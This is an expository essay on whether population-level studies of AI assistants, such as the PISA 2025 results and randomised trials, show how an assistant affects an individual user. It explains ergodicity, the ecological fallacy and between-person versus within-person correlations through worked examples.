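# Whether population-level evaluations reveal how AI systems affect individual users

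## What a population result could mean for one user

A population-level evaluation of an AI system produces a statistic over many users, such as an average score, a rate, a correlation or a difference between two groups. Most of the evidence on how AI assistants influence people has this form, and many of these studies measure each person only once or a few times. But people who use assistants often want to know whether the tool has changed how one particular person thinks. Psychologists and sociologists have studied since at least the 1930s when a result about many people also holds for one of them.

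The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. They also answered questions about their use of AI chatbots. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never use AI to draft their writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who do so every day or almost every day averaged 481. The gap of 28 points already allows for differences in students' social and economic backgrounds, and it is about as much as students learn in 18 months of school.

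Scores do not fall steadily with use, though. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA results, non-users score higher than their peers when the question is about using AI for specific schoolwork tasks. When the question is about using AI more generally, "to help me learn", weekly users score about as well as non-users. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, quotes the OECD's caution that the pattern may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it".

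Lena, an imaginary 15-year-old student, drafts nearly all her essays with an assistant. She has read about the 28-point difference and wants to know whether the assistant is weakening her reasoning. A science score only partly measures reasoning, but even if it measured nothing else, the result would be hard for her to use. The assistant may have lowered daily users' scores, or students who already found school hard may have turned to it more often. Both could be true of different students, and Lena could be unlike most of them. PISA tests each student once, so it provides no earlier score to compare with her present one.

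### People, occasions and variables

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed thinking of research data as a sample from a box with three dimensions: persons, variables and occasions. Each cell holds one person's value on one variable at one time, such as Lena's science score on the day of the test. Hamaker (2024) explains in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation* that the usual research designs fill different parts of the box.

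| Design | People | Occasions | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Many | One | Different people with each other |
| Randomised group trial | Many, with AI use assigned by chance | One or a few | The average of one group with the average of another |
| Panel | Many | A few, often months apart | Different people, and each person's few scores |
| Diary | Usually dozens or hundreds | Many, hours or days apart | Each person's occasions with one another |
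| N-of-1 trial | One | Many, with AI use assigned by chance | That person's periods with and without AI |

Researchers rarely collect data for much of the box. One of the larger attempts, the COGITO Study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, measured 100 people in each of two age groups on 100 variables over 100 days. Boker and Martin (2018), in *A Conversation between Theory, Methods, and Data*, use it to argue that people with different jobs need different slices of the box. A policy maker needs many persons and many variables at one time to learn how common a problem is in the country. An educator needs many persons and many occasions to learn what training does to people over time. Lena's question resembles that of a clinician, who needs a client's history, which means one person and many occasions.

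Even a complete record of what happened to every user on every day would not show an assistant's effect, because that also depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same person on the same day both with and without the assistant. Trials are designed to get around this by randomly assigning who uses the assistant, or when.

### Two associations and two effects

Four quantities follow from this, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

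The *between-person association* is how two variables are related across different people, for example whether heavier users of an assistant score lower than lighter users. The *within-person association* is how they are related across occasions in the same person, for example whether Lena scores lower in weeks when she uses the assistant more. For the between-person association, a researcher compares each score with the population average, while for Lena's within-person association, the researcher compares each of her scores with her own long-run average. If Lena usually gets 60 on a weekly quiz and gets 66 this week, when the class average is 75, her score is above her own average but below the class average.

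The *individual effect* is the difference between a person's outcome with AI and what that same person's outcome would have been without it. In the picture of the two boxes, it is Lena's score in the first box minus her score in the second. The *average effect* is the mean of these differences over a population. If AI use lowers the average score of 100 people by 2 points, all 100 may have lost 2 points, or 20 may have lost 20 points each while the other 80 gained 2.5 each. The net loss is 200 points in both cases.

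Even within one person, an association does not establish causation. Lena may use the assistant most in the weeks when the material is hardest, in which case her scores would dip in those weeks even if the assistant did her no harm.

### Typing speed and typing errors

The two associations can have opposite signs. The standard example, which the methodologist Ellen Hamaker has used since 2012, is typing. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, describe a sample of people who each type for one minute. The faster typists make fewer errors, probably because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But each typist makes more errors when trying to type faster. An office manager who saw only the result across people and told the staff to speed up would therefore get more errors.

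Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, simulated the example with 50 typists on 50 occasions each. On one occasion, the correlation between speed and errors across the typists was about −0.70. When Kurz computed the correlation separately for each typist, the results clustered around +0.3.

In Kurz's simulation, each score is the sum of a stable part, which differs from typist to typist, and an occasion part, which varies around it. Kurz gave the stable parts of speed and errors a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, and the occasion parts a variance of 0.0625 and a correlation of +0.3. Measuring all the typists on a single day captures both parts together, so the expected correlation between speed and errors is (−0.8 + 0.3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 0.0625), or about −0.74. This is close to the correlation for the stable parts because stable differences make up 94% of the variance.

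If the typists vary more from one occasion to the next, with a variance of 4, and both correlations stay the same, the single-day result becomes (−0.8 + 0.3 × 4) / (1 + 4), which is +0.08. A researcher would report that speed and errors are almost unrelated, although the relation is as strong as before both within each typist and between the typists' long-run averages. This illustrates Hamaker's general point that cross-sectional correlations, which come from measuring many people once, blend the association between people with the average association within them.

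With AI use, the pattern across a group could differ from the effect on each user, in either direction. If struggling students use assistants more, heavy users will score lower as a group, even if each of them does better in the weeks with more help. Heavy users may also score well as a group while each of them slowly gets worse, if stronger students are the ones who use assistants most.

An *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of reading a result about a population as a result about the individuals in it. The best-known warning is a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, who compared correlations between areas with correlations between people. Psychologists have since extended the argument to individuals, warning that a correlation across people may not hold across occasions in one person's life. Kurz treats the fallacy as something close to a special case of Simpson's paradox, in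 which an association in pooled data shrinks, disappears or reverses when one splits the data into groups, which in the typing data are the individual typists.

Percentages can lead to the same mistake. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. It does not follow that a particular student such as Lena has a 46% chance of being one of them, or that she uses a chatbot in 46% of weeks. The mistake often shows in the grammar. Hamaker and Hoekstra cite the psychologist Jaan Valsiner's finding that authors report their results in the plural and then explain them in the singular. For example, "Students who draft with AI every day score lower" describes the PISA data, but "When a student drafts with AI every day, her score falls" is a claim about a process inside one person, which PISA did not observe.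 Moving from the plural to the singular is safe when the process is ergodic. *Ergodicity* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) informally describes an ergodic process as one that has the same statistical characteristics no matter who is measured or when.

### Three separate gaps

When someone tells Lena that a study "doesn't apply to individuals", they could be making any of three objections. Each needs a different remedy, and a study can address one without addressing the others.

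*From differences between people to change within a person.* This inference is the problem with the 28 points. A larger sample would not solve it, because even if the OECD had tested all of the roughly 33 million 15-year-olds its sample represents, it would still have only one score for Lena. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps because it adds the missing dimension of the box.

Randomised experiments can estimate the average effect of AI use without bias from who chooses to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of these experiments, with 1,222 participants working on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. On average, people who had worked with AI help did worse afterwards on their own and gave up more readily. This is much better evidence than PISA's that AI use can cause a decline. But no participant did the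 same session both with and without help, so the experiments do not show how many people got worse, or whether some improved. The effect may vary, since persistence fell most among people who used the AI to get direct answers, though those people may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Statisticians can put limits on how widely individual effects vary, but the average alone does not show how AI use affects Lena.

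The declines in those experiments appeared after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and the paper does not establish what prolonged use does. The loss might build up over a year, fade as people get used to the tool, or turn into a gain. Another typing example shows why a short-term result cannot simply be extrapolated. In a simulation, Boker and Martin first follow four typists through ten tests in one day, and each makes more mistakes when typing faster. They then follow one typist through 100 days of training. Speed and accuracy both improve over the 100 days, although any ten sessions in a row still show the trade-off. The one-day result is correct, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of the training.

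*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers conversations between people and an AI over a month, which is far closer to ordinary use than a quarter of an hour. Participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while the measure of their independent thinking stayed low, at 6.3% in week 1, 7.4% in week 2 and 7.2% in week 4. These are also averages, however, so the steady level of independent thinking could mean that nobody changed or that some people's gains cancelled other people's losses.

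### Why the gaps matter for assistants

Research on drugs and on teaching methods faces the same gaps. Assistants are unusual partly because they adapt to the user. Two patients in a drug trial take the same tablet, but two people with a personalised assistant get different answers to the same request, and either may get a different answer six months later. "The effect of the assistant" is therefore the effect of many somewhat different treatments. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from language models daily for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations, some on an intake survey, and some on neither. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure and less from personalisation. This makes adaptation a slightly smaller concern, at least over five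 days, but gives more reason to worry about studies with a single session.

People also use assistants for a long time. *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students* surveyed 722 medical students, 695 of whom used generative AI. These users had used it for a median of 12 months, and 54.4% used it daily.

The assistant may also alter the ability that a researcher wants to measure. Boker and Martin distinguish a person's intrinsic capacity from functional ability, which is observable performance. Performance depends on capacity, but also on the person's goals and surroundings, and over long periods the use or neglect of an ability can change the capacity itself. The assistant is part of Lena's surroundings, so her essays could improve while her capacity to reason without help declined. The Star mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students in which AI use shortened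 homework time and raised homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results. Because homework and exam scores can move in opposite directions, a record of Lena's marks over the year would help her only if it included work she had done without the assistant.

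## The ergodicity argument and its limits

The 28 points in PISA are a difference between students, but Lena wants to know how she herself changes. Since 2004, psychologists who study the gap between differences among people and change within one person have often described it using ergodicity, a concept from nineteenth-century physics.

### From gases to people

Ludwig Boltzmann and other physicists wanted to explain properties of a gas, such as pressure, by the motion of its molecules. A pressure gauge reacts slowly compared with the molecular collisions that move it, so its reading is in effect an average over time. Calculating that average directly would require following every molecule from moment to moment, and a container of gas holds far too many to track. Physicists instead took an average at a single instant over an *ensemble*, an imagined collection of copies of the gas in different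 possible states. This method works if the two averages agree, and a system in which they agree is called ergodic.

In the early 1930s the mathematicians George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved theorems about when this happens. Birkhoff's theorem concerns systems whose statistical properties stay the same over time. In such a system, a quantity's long-run average equals its average over all possible states, unless the states fall into separate regions that the system never crosses between. If they do, the long-run average reflects only the region where the system started. Something similar could happen with people. A strong and a weak student may both have good and bad weeks, but if neither ever reaches the other's range, a researcher who follows one of them for years will not learn the average of the two.

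Measurement theorists such as Cattell had long known that differences between people might not match variation within each person. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, the methodologist Peter Molenaar appears to have been the first to connect this problem with ergodicity. He made the connection in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), using "idiographic" to mean the study of single individuals. The subtitle refers to bringing the person "back" into psychology because the field had once studied individuals. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, cites historical research showing that before the First World War, virtually all studies in journals of experimental psychology attributed their results to particular people, identified by name, letter or initials. Over the following decades, research on samples replaced this approach.

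Molenaar concluded that a pattern in the differences between people carries over to the variation within a person only under very strict conditions, which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) quotes him calling psychological statistics "incomplete" and adding, "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual". Some later writers have judged psychological statistics more harshly. Molenaar's proposed remedy was time-series analysis, which looks for patterns in many measurements of one person.

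### The two conditions

As psychologists use the term, a process is ergodic only if it is both stationary and homogeneous. *Stationarity* means that the statistical properties of each person's process, such as its mean, variance and correlations, do not change over time. *Homogeneity* means that these properties, including the long-run mean, are the same for everyone in the population.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet with 100 people as rows and 100 days as columns. Each cell holds one person's minutes of physical activity on one day. If activity is ergodic, the mean and standard deviation of any row match those of any column, apart from chance variation.

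When both conditions hold, a researcher can use one survey to describe the process inside every member of the population, or one person's long diary to describe everybody else. Results from this year also hold next year. If the relationship between AI use and reasoning met both conditions, Lena could read the PISA results as though they came from her own diary.

Homogeneity can fail because people respond differently or because their average levels differ. Hamaker and Schuurman describe schoolchildren, from a 1993 study by Bernhard Schmitz and Ellen Skinner, who feel more in control of a task after doing well at it. Some then put in more effort, while others relax and put in less. In a second, invented example, a researcher finds in diary data that each participant's anxiety falls by the same amount after an alcoholic drink. But when the researcher surveys a large sample on one evening, the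 people who drank more are more anxious. The association reverses because people differ in their average levels of drinking and anxiety, which is enough to make the process non-homogeneous.

Such reversals also occur in real data. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain imaging and behavioural data from more than 4,000 people. They found that associations between the two reversed when they made comparisons within people instead of between them.

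### What a cross-sectional correlation contains

A short derivation shows where the reversal comes from. Let *x* be a student's hours of AI use in a week and *y* the score on an unaided test, which students take without AI help. Each value has two parts, as in Kurz's typing simulation:

x = a + u

y = b + v

Here *a* and *b* are the student's long-run means, while *u* and *v* are that week's deviations from them. A survey measures many students in one week. The covariance of *x* and *y* across those students, which is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, expands into four terms:

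Cov(x, y) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, v) + Cov(u, b) + Cov(u, v)

The two middle terms are zero. Every student's deviations average out to zero, whatever that student's long-run mean, so the means carry no information about whether this week's deviation will be positive or negative. The last term is the average of the product *uv*. To find it, one can average *uv* over the weeks of each student, which gives that student's own within-person covariance, and then average the results over students. This leaves:

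cross-sectional covariance = covariance of people's long-run means + average within-person covariance

The derivation assumes that each student has a stable long-run mean and that the survey took place in an ordinary week, but not that the students are alike.

Dividing by the standard deviations of *x* and *y* turns the covariances into correlations. The result is the formula in Hamaker (2024), *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, which is a weighted sum of the between-person and within-person correlations. The weights depend on the shares of each variable's variance that lie between people and within them. If these shares are the same for both variables, the weights equal the shares.

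Suppose that 80% of the variance in both AI use and unaided scores lies between people. The between-person correlation is +0.5, and every user's within-person correlation is −0.3. If everyone's values also fluctuate to the same degree, the survey will show:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.40 − 0.06 = +0.34

Heavier users do better on the unaided test, but every user does worse in weeks of heavier use. The survey's positive sign is therefore wrong for every user, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in it. A stronger relation within people would not necessarily reveal the problem. Even if every within-person correlation were −1, the survey would still show a positive relation, 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20.

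Students' limited time could plausibly produce such numbers. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* contrasts cases like height and weight, which increase together both across people and in a growing child, with cases in which two kinds of performance depend on one resource. People with more of the resource can do more of both, but anyone who spends it on one has less left for the other. Students with free evenings may spend longer with an assistant and also practise more on their own, but for any one of them an hour with the assistant may replace an hour of practice.

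One trap in the formula is that its "within-person correlation" comes from pooling everyone's deviations, so it can differ from the average of people's separate correlations. Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation*, an online supplement to the paper, gives the example of a population in which half the people have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, for an average of 0.5. The pooled correlation is only 0.32 because the people with the weaker correlation fluctuate more, with a variance of 5 against 1.25, and so count for more.

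The weights can also add up to less than one. In another of Hamaker's examples, differences between people account for 10% of the variance in one variable and 90% in the other, so both weights are 0.3. With a between-person correlation of 0.5 and a pooled within-person correlation of 0.32, the cross-sectional correlation is about 0.25, which is lower than both. The same could happen in AI research if people's use of assistants varies a lot from week to week while their reasoning ability stays fairly steady. A weak correlation in a survey would then be poor evidence that use and ability are only weakly related.

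Averaging a few measurements per person reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) explains that an average over a limited number of occasions still contains some of the fluctuation within each person. If a researcher in the example above averages five weeks per student, and deviations in different weeks are unrelated, the correlation between these averages is (0.40 − 0.06/5) / (0.8 + 0.2/5), or about 0.46. This correlation approaches 0.5 as the number of weeks grows.

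### Learning and loss of skill

The derivation gave every student a fixed long-run mean, but learning or losing a skill changes that mean. If Lena's unaided scores fall from around 60 to around 54 over a year, the process that produces them is by definition not stationary. If an assistant lastingly changes how someone reasons, full ergodicity fails for that person. It would therefore be inconsistent to infer from a survey that assistants erode each user's reasoning and to justify that inference by assuming ergodicity.

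The stationarity assumption may be close enough to true over short periods. Hamaker and Schuurman point out that stationarity depends on a study's length and how finely it measures. Lena's underlying ability could be steady enough over two weeks for a diary to show how her daily scores vary with her daily use. But the diary would almost certainly not reveal a loss of 6 points a year, which is less than a quarter of a point in two weeks.

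Research on child development has faced a version of this problem for much longer. *Beyond Structure and Change* describes the field's traditional assumption that differences between older and younger children show how children develop. The equivalent for AI assistants would be comparing people who have used one for a year with people who have just started. That comparison can reveal the average change over the year if the two groups would have scored alike at the start and differ only in how long they have used the assistant. It does not require ergodicity, but it does not show how each user changed.

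*Beyond Structure and Change* mentions the middle position that an average course of development can describe a population well without describing any one child well. Suppose twelve users each lose 12 points on an unaided test within a single month, each in a different month of the year. Their average falls by 1 point a month. This smooth decline correctly describes the group, but none of the twelve declines gradually. If Lena took the average curve as a forecast, she would expect to notice a slow slide and have time to react.

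### Adolf and Fried's objection

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) stated a strict form of Molenaar's argument, writing that findings about groups generalise to individuals only if the processes are ergodic. They supported their warning with six sets of repeated measurements.

In a 2019 letter to the same journal, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried objected to the word "only". If a process is ergodic, all its statistical properties carry over between the group and the individual. But a researcher usually needs only one or two of them to carry over, and these may do so even when others do not.

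An average effect can match the effect on every individual even when the process is not ergodic. In a hypothetical case, three students have long-run unaided scores of 50, 65 and 80. After a month with an assistant, each scores 4 points lower than they would have without it. The students have different means, so the process is not homogeneous, and their scores have shifted, so it is not stationary either. Yet the average effect and the effect on each student are both −4. Hamaker and Schuurman's drinking example works in much the same way, since anxiety falls by the same amount in everyone after a drink. A researcher who had studied one participant could have predicted the fall for the others, even though the process is not ergodic.

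Adolf and Fried therefore prefer to speak of degrees of equivalence between the two levels. They draw on Manuel Voelkle and colleagues, who proposed *conditional equivalence* in 2014. Two levels that differ in the raw data may match once a researcher controls for whatever makes people differ from one another or change over time.

Controlling for differences between students can correct the misleading correlation of +0.34 in the earlier example. Subtracting each student's long-run means leaves only the deviations, which correlate at −0.3 in every student, so one week's deviations from many students would give the right answer for each of them. But a researcher needs repeated measurements to know those means, and a survey that measures everyone once can control only for the characteristics it records.

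Suppose the survey records students' earlier school results. These results account for half of the between-person variance in both AI use and unaided scores, and they fully explain why the long-run means are correlated. Among students with the same earlier results, the covariance of the long-run means is then zero and the between-person variance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the within-person part is unchanged. The correlation in the survey becomes −0.06 / (0.4 + 0.2), or −0.10. This has the same sign as each student's own correlation but only a third of its size, so the equivalence is partial.

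Conditional ergodicity may be much harder to achieve in actual surveys. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* discusses it for people who practised a set of cognitive tasks for about half a year. Differences between people at any one time come from a far longer history with many more tasks, while a person's daily ups and downs reflect short-term processes. The paper concludes that highly complex and individualised models may be necessary. Students likewise bring years of schooling to their first session with an assistant, and a few background questions are unlikely to capture that history. Adolf and Fried accept this difficulty and write that the number of factors a researcher must control for, and whether the result is still meaningful afterwards, will depend on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

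Random assignment is another way to achieve conditional equivalence. When chance decides who uses the assistant, use has no systematic relation to students' long-run scores, so the covariance of 0.40 that distorted the survey's result disappears. The researcher doesn't need to know which differences between students would have caused the distortion. Adolf and Fried say that the treatment effect can then be interpreted as the effect within the average person, as long as it is stable over time. Both qualifications matter for Lena, because she may not resemble the average person and she wants to know about a whole year.

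Adolf and Fried also find the strict argument too narrow, because it focuses more on differences between people than on instability over time. Effects within a day can differ from effects across days, and an analysis that mixes them describes neither correctly. An hour with the assistant might help Lena on a test that afternoon but leave her a little less practised a month later.

The two sides are closer than the word "only" suggests. Adolf and Fried acknowledge that Fisher and colleagues briefly mention the graded view. In their 2018 paper, Fisher and colleagues write that neglecting ergodicity could have consequences ranging from zero to catastrophic, depending on the process, and that researchers must show group and individual variation to be consistent before generalising from one to the other. This position is compatible with conditional equivalence. The remaining difference is largely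 one of emphasis, as Fisher's group stresses the danger of untested generalisation and Adolf and Fried stress the conditions under which generalisation can succeed. Both groups recommend measuring the same people many times.

### How much a non-ergodic population can reveal

Some writers go further than Fisher's group. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that mathematical theorems rule out ergodicity for anything that varies, changes and develops, and that we therefore can't learn anything about variation within a person from differences between people. The premise is mostly right for psychology, though whether a process is close to ergodic over some period is an empirical question. But the conclusion does not follow, because the two kinds of variation can differ and still constrain each other.

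By the formula for the cross-sectional correlation, when 80% of the variance in both variables lies between people, a survey correlation of +0.34 is compatible with any within-person correlation from −1 to +1. Suppose instead that only 20% lies between people, because use and scores both fluctuate a great deal from week to week. Since the between-person correlation must lie between −1 and +1, the pooled within-person correlation must lie between (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.8 and (0.34 + 0.2) / 0.8, or about +0.18 and +0.68. The researcher would need repeated measurements, perhaps from an earlier study, to know the 20%, and some individuals could still be exceptions. But given that figure, one survey would be enough to show that the pooled association within people is positive.

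*What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulations to illustrate that within-person processes are independent of between-person differences. They can be independent in a simulation because whoever builds it can combine any correlation between people with any correlation within them. Outside simulations, the two are often linked because changes within people accumulate into differences between them. For example, if each week of heavy use slightly weakened a student's reasoning, long-term heavy users would eventually score lower than they otherwise would have. Their scores would be evidence about the weekly process, but only weak evidence, because heavy and light users differ in many other ways.

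A few inferences about individuals don't require any assumption about ergodicity. If an assistant causes an average loss of 2 points, at least one user must have lost 2 points or more. The average effect is also a reasonable first estimate for a user who knows nothing about how she differs from the people in a trial, though it may be very uncertain. For example, if individual effects follow a bell curve around −2 with a standard deviation of 5, about a third of users gain from the assistant.

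Speelman, Parker and colleagues searched three highly cited journals of clinical, educational and cognitive psychology for what they call the ergodic fallacy, which is to assume ergodicity without checking. They found it in the vast majority of the work they examined. This is a serious criticism of how psychologists reason, but it does not show how many of their conclusions are false. A researcher who generalises to individuals without checking may still be right about most of those individuals.

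### Ergodicity and cause

Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen (2020) write that modern researchers in psychology and biomedicine make an ergodic assumption when they infer cause and effect: that the average response of a representative sample allows predictions about its individual members. People often rely on this assumption when they apply an average effect to an individual, but they do not need it to estimate the average effect itself. A randomised experiment can do that even if every participant responds differently.

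Conversely, even a perfectly ergodic series does not show what would have happened to Lena without the assistant, because ergodicity is a property of the distribution of observations. The debate about ergodicity can obscure this.

Suppose that half of Lena's school weeks are hard and half are easy, in random order. In a hard week she has an 80% chance of using the assistant and scores 50 on an unaided test. In an easy week she has a 20% chance of using it and scores 70. Her score depends only on the difficulty of the week, but she averages 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 in weeks with the assistant and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 in weeks without it.

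If every other student follows the same pattern, with hard and easy weeks of their own, the process is stationary and homogeneous. A survey of many thousands of students in one week would give averages very close to 54 and 66, and so would a long enough diary kept by Lena. The 12-point gap in the population is therefore also Lena's gap, even though the assistant has no effect on her score.

Another imaginary student, Tom, uses the assistant in a random half of his weeks, regardless of how hard they are. In weeks with the assistant, he has an 80% chance of scoring 50 and a 20% chance of scoring 70. In weeks without it, those chances are reversed. The assistant causes this difference, lowering his score by 12 points on average. Yet Tom's record of AI use and scores has exactly the same statistical properties as Lena's. A population of students like Lena and Tom would therefore be ergodic in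 both variables, even though the assistant harms only the students like Tom.

Lundh reports a related argument by the psychologist John Richters about a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. The correlation has at least seven possible explanations, including influence in either direction, mutual influence, and a third factor that causes both. Researchers usually assume that one of these is correct for everybody and try to find out which. Richters thinks it is much more likely that different explanations apply to different people, and that for some people there is no causal link.

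More observations of the same kind would not tell Lena and Tom apart. A record of how hard each week was would help, because Lena's scores are the same with and without the assistant in weeks of equal difficulty. Without such a record, each student could toss a coin every week to decide whether to use the assistant. Over enough weeks, the gap between Lena's average scores with and without it would shrink towards zero, while Tom's would stay at about 12 points.

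## What repeated measurements of people show

Warnings against generalising from groups to individuals usually rely on hypothetical or contrived examples, as Discover's *Psychology, Neuroscience* points out. Fisher and colleagues instead measured the gap between the two levels in six existing datasets. None of the six concerns technology or reasoning, but they show how much the relationship between two variables can differ from person to person. One of the paper's best-known figures also shows how easy it is to make mistakes when comparing groups with individuals.

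### One table read in two directions

In the first dataset, 78 people received a text message four times a day for 30 days and rated their mood, worry and avoidance on sliders from 0 to 100. Forty-three had an anxiety disorder, major depression or both, and 35 were healthy. The second dataset came from a sleep study of 69 people, with an average of 925 observations each of heart rate and of respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the speeding and slowing of the heart with each breath. The other four datasets contain reports of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. People with personality disorders answered once a day for 100 days. Two groups of patients and trial volunteers answered ten times a day for six days before any treatment began. Dutch volunteers answered three times a day for 30 days.

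Fisher and colleagues arranged each variable's data in a table with a column for every person and a row for every occasion. They treated each column as one person's history and each row as a survey of the group. From the first dataset, they drew 78 random occasions per person, which gave them 78 surveys of 78 people to compare with the 78 histories. The surveys and histories cover the same people and questions, so a different sample or questionnaire can't explain a disagreement between them.

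The averages agreed for 14 of the 15 variables. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this agreement, so it is weak evidence that group results generalise to individuals. In a complete table, the average of the column averages equals the average of the row averages, because both are the average of all the cells. If half of a class scores 40 every week and the other half scores 80, both averages are 60, although no student ever scores 60. Homogeneity would require each person's own average to match the group's, which this comparison does not test.

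### Nine correlations

Fisher and colleagues chose nine pairs of variables. They computed each pair's correlation within each person over time and across people at each time point, then compared the two sets of results.

| Pair of variables | Average correlation within people | Average correlation in cross-sections | Standard deviation across people | Standard deviation across cross-sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
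| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia | −0.35 | −0.39 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant feelings, dataset 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| The same, dataset 4 | −0.33 | −0.26 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| The same, dataset 5 | −0.58 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
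| Calmer feelings, dataset 6 | −0.46 | −0.66 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| More excited feelings, dataset 6 | −0.39 | −0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine averages as agreeing and five as disagreeing. They put heart rate among the disagreements even though −0.35 and −0.39 are close, presumably because of a second analysis that accounted for the similarity between a person's successive measurements. In that analysis, they predicted each value from the values just before it and correlated only what was left over. The within-person average for heart rate weakened to −0.18, while the other averages moved by 0.07 at most.

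No clear association changed sign between the two levels, unlike in the typing example and the brain imaging results of Mistry and colleagues. A psychologist who relied on the cross-sections would have been right that worry and depressed mood go together in the average person, but would have greatly overestimated how strong the link is.

The formula for the cross-sectional correlation in Hamaker's work helps explain the gap between 0.47 and 0.75. If the pooled correlation within people is about 0.47 and the variance shares are the same for both variables, a survey can reach 0.75 only if at least 53% of the variance lies between people, because the between-person correlation can't exceed 1. A share that large is plausible because the sample combined patients with healthy people, and patients tend to score high on both depressed mood and loss of pleasure all month. The survey correlation therefore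 partly reflects who was ill, and a survey of the patients alone might have come closer to 0.47.

Reasoning ability changes more slowly than mood, so differences between people would probably dominate a one-day survey of reasoning even more.

### A ratio that grows with the sample

Fisher and colleagues also report a much larger discrepancy. Across the 15 variables, the "intraindividual" standard deviation is between 3.79 and 13.20 times as large as the "interindividual" one, and 7.85 times as large on average. Taken at face value, this would mean that people vary around their own averages nearly eight times as much as they differ from one another.

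For depressed mood, the two figures are 22.01 and 2.77 points on the scale from 0 to 100. The second is very unlikely to describe how people differ. If it did, and the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the sample would be within 3 points of the average, even though more than half had an anxiety or depressive disorder and the rest were healthy.

The number makes sense if it is the spread of a *group average*. Averaging *n* unrelated scores divides their standard deviation by √n. If individual scores on one occasion have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the average of 78 of them has a standard deviation of 25/√78, or about 2.8.

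If this explanation is right, the ratios should be near the square root of each sample's size, and on the whole they are. The square roots run from 7.6 to 9.1, and the average ratio is 7.85. In the third dataset, with 83 people per cross-section, the two ratios are 9.25 and 9.14, while √83 is 9.11. Dividing every ratio by the square root of its sample size gives values from about 0.5 to 1.7, with an average of 0.93, so the factor of eight disappears. With 7,800 people instead of 78, the ratio for depressed mood would have been about 80, even if each person's mood varied just as much.

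The paper's discussion suggests that the standard error of the mean, the spread of a group average, may be a more appropriate measure of variability between individuals. Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a 2019 letter to the same journal, *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia responded with *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". The subtitle describes how much a survey's result would shift if it were repeated with the same people on another occasion, which is different from how much those people differ from each other.

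The objection also weakens the paper's main result, that the standard deviation of correlations was 2.09 to 4 times as large across people as across cross-sections. (The abstract incorrectly calls this a difference in variance.) Each cross-sectional correlation summarises the whole group, so their spread mostly shows how precisely one survey can measure the group's correlation.

Fisher and colleagues find it alarming that a range that should cover 99.7% of correlations according to the group data covers only 68% of the individual ones. This is a fair warning against mistaking a survey's margin of error for the range of individual users, but the 68% largely reflects the sample size. A survey with a hundred times as many people would have a margin a tenth as wide, which would cover only about 8% of the same individuals.

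One result does not fit this explanation well. When Fisher and colleagues repeated the analysis of excited feelings in the sixth dataset with 900 people, the cross-sectional correlations still had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with about 0.03 expected from chance alone. Participants had answered between 0 and 93 times, so the later cross-sections may have contained far fewer than 900 people. The true correlation may also have changed during the month.

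### How much the individuals differ

The spread of the individual correlations does not depend on any comparison with cross-sections, and it survives the criticism. Some of it is still chance, because a correlation calculated from a limited number of reports is never exact. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the analysis that removed the resemblance between successive reports gave an average correlation of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.22. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. Independent sources of variation add up as variances, so the real differences between people have a standard deviation of about

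√(0.22² − 0.07²) = 0.21

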